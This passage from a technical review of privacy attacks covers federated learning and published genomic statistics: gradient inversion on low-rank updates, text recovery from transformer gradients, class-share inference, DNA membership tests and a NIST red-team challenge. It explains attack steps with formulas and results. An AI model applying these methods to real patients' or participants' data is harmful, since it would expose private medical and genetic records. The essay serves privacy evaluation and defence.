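Training 2,000 large transformers would take a lot of compute, but a smaller version of the experiment is feasible. Jagielski and colleagues trained nearly 30,000 small networks for their CIFAR-10 results in less than a week on one GPU. Adapters on frozen features, like those in Eklund's preliminary test, also take little compute to train. A clear leak in the smaller experiment would disprove a general claim that such matrices are private. If no leak were found, the full protocol would still be untested.

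### Reconstructing images from low-rank updates

Attacks already exist for the low-rank updates that nodes send in Eklund's protocol. In gradient inversion, the server searches for an image that would have produced the gradient it received. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) tested gradient inversion on low-rank updates to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. They used an existing attack that searches among the outputs of an image generator.

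Low-rank gradients contain less information than full ones, so very different images can produce nearly the same gradient. The attack often recovered images with their patches in the wrong places. To fix this, the server gives the nodes a model that adds trainable positional embeddings, vectors that mark each patch's position, in every layer. The gradient of these embeddings has a separate row for each position, so the server can work out where each patch belongs.

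Badiya and colleagues call this server honest but curious because it plants no harmful weights and the changed model is at least as accurate. But it adds parameters to make replies more revealing, so it is close to the malicious server described at the start. Their attacker also knows the labels and usually has a generator trained on similar images. The table compares the attack with and without the trainable positional embeddings.

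| Private images behind the update | PSNR, without / with | SSIM, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 image, one training step | 15.8 / 25.9 | 0.34 / 0.79 |
| One face, one step | 12.5 / 22.4 | 0.30 / 0.75 |
| Four faces, one step | 11.0 / 17.3 | 0.19 / 0.47 |
| 16 faces, one step | 10.8 / 12.8 | 0.18 / 0.24 |
| 32 faces, one step | 10.6 / 11.9 | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| 16 CIFAR-10 images, eight steps | 10.8 / 13.6 | 0.08 / 0.24 |

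In the easiest case, the typical pixel error fell from about 16% of the full range to 5%. With 32 faces, the positional embeddings made almost no difference. With 16 images and eight steps, an older attack without a generator had a slightly higher PSNR (about 14), so the improved attack wasn't clearly better there.

A hospital with 1,000 X-rays and batches of 16 would take 63 steps in a single pass over its data, far more than any setting in these experiments. Eklund's proposal doesn't call for trainable positional embeddings, so the figures obtained with them don't apply to it directly. The experiments therefore don't show that a server could reconstruct X-rays from a normal round of this protocol, but they do show that low rank alone is not a defence. Even at rank 16, the lowest tested, trainable positional embeddings raised PSNR by more than 10 decibels for a single image.

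Secure aggregation over four nodes with one image each lowered SSIM only to 0.59, about the same as for a batch of four at one node. Clipping the gradient had almost no effect on a single image (SSIM 0.77), as expected, because clipping changes only the gradient's length and the attack compares directions. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per entry lowered SSIM to 0.03, but stronger noise also made the trained model less accurate.

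With larger batches, a malicious server can do better than the new attack. PEFTLeak, an earlier attack that plants specially designed weights, reached an SSIM of 0.59 on batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.11 for the new attack. PEFTLeak stopped working once nodes changed the planted weights during training.

### Text, paired records and class shares

Gradients of language models can reveal text almost word for word. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the gradient of a transformer's attention weights has the form ZᵀG, where Z has one row per token of the private text and G contains the error signals. Every column of this gradient is therefore a linear combination of the token vectors. If there are fewer tokens than features, the gradient reveals the subspace that contains the token vectors, as a second-moment matrix does for a small node's embeddings.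 The attack searches for token vectors that lie in these subspaces across 15 layers.

On the 4-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3, the attack recovered 99% of the tokens from one 16-token text and 92% from a batch of eight. These figures are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure overlap regardless of word order. With noise of 10⁻⁴ on each gradient entry, the scores fell to 94% for the single text and 28% for the batch. An earlier subspace attack dropped to zero under even weaker noise. Kalikman and colleagues found that noise up to about 10⁻² hardly affected training accuracy, so noise that preserves accuracy may still leave short texts exposed.

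These were full gradients from a single step. In Eklund's protocol, a fixed matrix first compresses each token vector to r numbers, where r is the rank, and the node trains a second matrix that expands them. The subspace then reveals nothing about individual tokens once there are at least r independent ones. Low-rank training more commonly adjusts both matrices, and Badiya and colleagues note that the earlier subspace attack works on low-rank updates only if the number of tokens does not exceed the rank. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 16 by 16, has 196 tokens, so a low rank would probably block this kind of attack. A short clinical note might still be at risk if the node trained on it alone.

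Hospitals that have images and text for the same patients face a further risk. In *MMGIA*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) first reconstruct the image and the text separately from their gradients. They then embed both reconstructions with CLIP, take a weighted average of the embeddings, and adjust each reconstruction to bring it closer to that average. The reconstruction that better reproduces its gradient gets more weight. For example, if the quality scores are 0.9 for the text and 0.3 for the image, the text gets 75% of the weight. They report better reconstructions than from attacks on either type of data alone. This supports the concern about the strong correlations that Eklund expects in such hospitals' updates, though it doesn't apply to hospitals with only one type of data.

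Updates can also reveal each class's share of a batch. For a standard classifier, the gradient for a class's bias in the last layer equals the average probability the model predicts for that class minus the class's share of the batch. If a model gives pneumonia an average probability of 0.5 and the gradient is −0.3, then 80% of the batch had pneumonia.

After many steps the calculation is no longer exact, but an attacker can learn the relationship from simulations. In *Fed-Listing* (2026), a curious server simulates federations with known class shares and trains a model to infer the shares from last-layer gradients. In *Whispers of Data* (2025), Ma, Gao and colleagues simulate nodes about the same size as the target and report that their attack still works under differential privacy. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which protects individual records rather than the proportions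 of a large dataset.

### Why the most revealing message matters

The server can use any of a node's messages, so a protocol is no more private than its most revealing message. Messages can also reveal more together than separately. In Eklund's protocol, for example, the server doesn't have each node's adapter, which makes it harder to test guesses against the low-rank update. If the server could work out the adapter from the anchor matrices, it would no longer face that obstacle, even if the matrices revealed nothing about patients directly.

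The experiment on anchor matrices would largely show how private FLESD is, because its nodes send only information about public samples. Eklund's protocol involves several messages, and the experiment would measure leakage from only one of them.

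## What happened with published genomic statistics

Researchers tested most of the attacks described so far on benchmark data they had chosen. In genetics, the question of what shared statistics reveal about private data arose for real studies that had already published averages over their participants.

A genome-wide association study compares people who have a disease with people who don't at hundreds of thousands of markers, places in the genome where one letter of DNA differs between people. A marker usually has two variants, and everyone carries two copies of the marker, so the fraction of a person's copies that are a given variant is 0, 0.5 or 1. The average of this fraction over a group is the variant's allele frequency. A list of the patients' allele frequencies is therefore a kind of prototype, with each patient's fractions in place of an embedding.

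### A membership test on allele frequencies

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to help forensic scientists tell whether a person's DNA is in a sample left by many people. Their test needs the person's own markers, the frequencies in the mixture, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. If y is the person's value at one marker, p the reference frequency and m the frequency in the mixture, the test computes

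D = |y − p| − |y − m|.

Suppose the reference frequency is 0.40 and the mixture's is 0.42. A person with two copies of the variant has y = 1, so D = 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02. A person with none has D = 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02. The final score is the average of D over all s markers, divided by its standard error (the standard deviation of D divided by √s). For someone outside the mixture, the positive and negative values should roughly cancel. Someone in the mixture has pulled every frequency slightly towards their own values, so their score is higher.

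In simulations with mixtures of 10 to 1,000 people, about 25,000 markers were enough to detect someone who contributed 1% of the DNA, with a p-value below one in a million. With 50,000 markers, the test could detect a contribution of 0.1%, or one person in 1,000. For 50,000 markers and 1,000 people, the tracing formula for averages gives a gap of about 7 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for a prototype of 512 numbers averaged over 1,000 people.

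Homer and colleagues also mixed real DNA. Their largest mixtures contained more than 200 people, some of whom contributed only about 0.1% each. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test identified every contributor whose DNA was checked, with no false positives. It separated contributors from others equally well with 50,000 of the 504,605 markers on one type of chip. In mixtures of two people, the test also flagged the contributors' parents and children, so an attacker could use a relative's DNA to detect a participant.

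The same test works on a study's published frequencies. On 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed summary files from the public parts of two databases (NIH, 2008). The databases covered more than 60,000 patients, according to the Los Angeles Times article *DNA profiles blocked from public access*. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston withdrew similar files. Researchers could still use the NIH data, but they had to apply and agree to keep them confidential.

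### Identifying participants from correlations

Removing the files did not affect journal articles. These rarely list frequencies at tens of thousands of markers, but they often report how strongly the markers near a disease gene correlate with one another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Your Identity and Disease from Research Papers*, showed that such correlations can be much more revealing than frequencies. (This is not the group that designed VPDR.)

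The statistic they used is r², the squared correlation between two markers. Let X be a table with one DNA sequence per row and a 1 wherever the sequence has the rarer variant. The second-moment matrix XᵀX and the number of sequences determine every correlation. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Squaring hides whether a correlation is positive or negative. The attacker uses a constraint solver to find the counts that fit the published r² values, p-values and group sizes, and the published frequency of one marker. With r² rounded to two decimals, the solver recovered 99% of the signs.
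2. The attacker computes the same correlations in a public reference group.
3. For each pair of markers, the attacker subtracts the reference correlation from the study's. The attacker adds the difference to the target's score if the target has the common variant at both markers or the rarer one at both, and subtracts it otherwise.

If two markers have a correlation of 0.30 in the study and 0.25 in the reference group, a target's score rises by 0.05 when they have the rarer variant at both markers and falls by 0.05 when they have it at only one.

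Wang and colleagues tested this on 174 markers around a gene linked to breast cancer. They fitted a statistical model to 230 real sequences and drew 400 simulated ones from it, 200 for the study group and 200 for the reference group. At a false positive rate of 5%, the correlation test identified 80% of participants, while Homer's test on the frequencies of the same markers identified about 9%. Homer's test would have needed around 5,000 markers to do as well.

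If the scores are normally distributed, these rates correspond to gaps of about 2.5 and 0.3 standard deviations between participants and outsiders, so the correlation test's gap is about eight times as large. The tracing formula predicts a ratio of about nine, because 174 markers form 15,051 pairs. Markers this close together are far from independent, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The 80% appears to come from simulations with one fixed target, and some people's sequences are easier to identify than others'. In a separate simulation with varying targets, the test detected nearly all participants in groups of 50, 67% in groups of 200, and 18% in groups of 1,600. Rounding the correlations to the nearest 0.1 gave little protection, since the test kept 85% of its power. The test was weaker but still worked when the reference group had a related but different ancestry.

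The second attack recovers the sequences themselves. Like the attack of Hanada and colleagues on yes-or-no clinical variables, it uses integer programming to find a table that fits the pairwise counts. There are too many combinations of 174 markers to try them all, so the attacker first solves blocks of about ten neighbouring markers. People inherit neighbouring markers together, so only a few combinations occur within a block. The attacker then joins the blocks using the markers they share and the correlations between blocks. The attack recovered all 174 markers for 100 participants within 12 hours on an ordinary computer.

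That attack started from the pairwise counts, which are harder to obtain than the signs. The solver recovered 95% of the pairwise frequencies from r² values rounded to four decimals, but only half from values rounded to two. Both attacks also assume that the study had separated each person's two copies of the genome into distinct sequences. Wang and colleagues left the harder case, in which the copies are not separated, to later work.

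### Why NIH reopened most summary results

NIH kept its summary files under controlled access for about ten years, then announced on 1 November 2018 that it would reopen most of them. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018) gives NIH's reasons. Summary results help researchers find variants that contribute to disease, and after consultations NIH judged the risk to participants low. Journals and other public databases had continued to publish such results, yet NIH knew of no case where anyone had used them to match a person to a study, except in research demonstrating that it was possible.

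The lack of known cases is limited evidence that none have occurred, because an attacker can download a public file and run the test privately, and neither the study's researchers nor the participant would necessarily find out. The same difficulty applies to federated learning. The attacks on prototypes and shared embeddings described in earlier sections were all research experiments, which show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone has done it.

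NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019) acknowledge that someone who has a participant's genome can still use summary results to determine whether that person was in, for example, the disease group. Institutions can therefore keep a study's results under controlled access if it involves an isolated population, a rare condition or a stigmatised trait. For studies already in the databases, institutions had until 1 May 2019 to request controlled access or more time; otherwise, the results became public.

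The FAQs define summary results as allele frequencies and measures of association between markers and traits, such as p-values and effect sizes. They don't mention the correlations between markers that made the stronger attack possible. The decision to reopen access is therefore better evidence of how NIH weighs the risk from averages than of how it weighs the risk from second-order statistics.

A draft policy from December 2025 (NIH, 2025) keeps this distinction between individual and summary data. It would require controlled access for individual genomic data but lists genomic summary results among the types that typically should not need it. Public comments closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final version.

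NIH has been stricter about trained models. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) prohibits researchers from sharing generative models trained on human genomic data from NIH controlled-access repositories, or the parameters of those models. Two months later, NIH asked for ways to limit leakage from such models in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). A federation training a generative model on these data would have to check whether exchanging model updates counts as sharing parameters.

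### The NIST red-team challenge

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers to attack federated models trained on genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry that did best at membership inference against both the models with no noise and those with weak noise.

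Four nodes each trained a small neural network to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker controlled the server and could submit any record to a node's model and see the probabilities it gave the four colours. One node colluded by giving the attacker its training records. For each of 73 soybean records, the attacker had to identify which node, if any, had trained on it. Random assignment would get about 26% right.

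De Carvalho Bertoli trained seven standard classifiers to guess a record's membership from a model's output. An eighth classifier combined their guesses with the model's loss on the record, using weights learned from the colluding node's records. The table compares this attack with seven simpler ones. It also gives the share of members found at the colluding node, where membership was known, and the accuracy of models trained in a separate simulation.

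| | No noise | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records assigned correctly, combined attack | 53% | 38% | 25% |
| Records assigned correctly, best simpler attack | 30% | 29% | 27% |
| Members found at 1% false positives, combined attack | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Members found at 1% false positives, loss alone | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy at predicting seed colour | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

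A result of 53% is much stronger here than in a membership attack, which answers a yes-or-no question that guessing gets right 50% of the time. De Carvalho Bertoli calls the 53% modest, comparing it with the 53% to 60% that good membership attacks usually reach. At ε = 200, the combined attack placed 28 of the 73 records correctly, compared with about 19 expected from guessing. Its lead over the best simpler attack at that ε could be due to chance.

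At the colluding node, an attack using only the loss found 12 of the 13 members without noise. At ε = 200 it found none, but the combined attack still found four. Someone who tested only the loss would have concluded that weak noise was enough to protect the members. With only 13 members, however, each one changes the detection rate by almost 8 percentage points.

None of the three settings gave both an accurate model and strong protection. At ε = 10 the attacks failed, but the model did about as well as guessing the seed colour, which would be right about 25% of the time. The attacked models had trained for 100 passes over a small number of records, which encourages memorisation and makes attacks easier. The accuracy simulation used at most 20 passes per round and divided the records evenly between nodes, which makes training easier. The challenge therefore tests a difficult case for privacy,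 with far more features than records. Its attacks used class probabilities, not prototypes or Gram matrices.

### How far the comparison with embeddings holds

The same arithmetic applies to embeddings. A prototype has far fewer entries than a list of allele frequencies, but a node may also have far fewer patients than a genetic study. By the tracing formula, a prototype of 512 numbers averaged over 20 patients is as traceable as the frequencies of 25,600 independent markers over 1,000 participants.

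Genomic statistics differ from prototypes mainly in what an attacker needs to know about the target. A person's genome stays essentially the same for life, so an attacker who gets it from a small blood sample or another database can test it against every study that has published suitable statistics. Testing a patient's X-ray against a prototype also requires the hospital's encoder, and a second X-ray of the same patient gives a somewhat different embedding.

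If the encoder is fixed and public, as in FedCGS, an attacker who has an X-ray file can use it the way a genome is used in the attack on genomic statistics, and can test it against every upload made with that encoder. However, an X-ray is usually harder to obtain from outside the health system than a DNA sample.

Of the genomic attacks, recovering whole sequences applies least well to embeddings. It worked because each marker has only two possible values and neighbouring markers occur in few combinations. Embeddings consist of continuous numbers, so an attacker can't list the possibilities in the same way.
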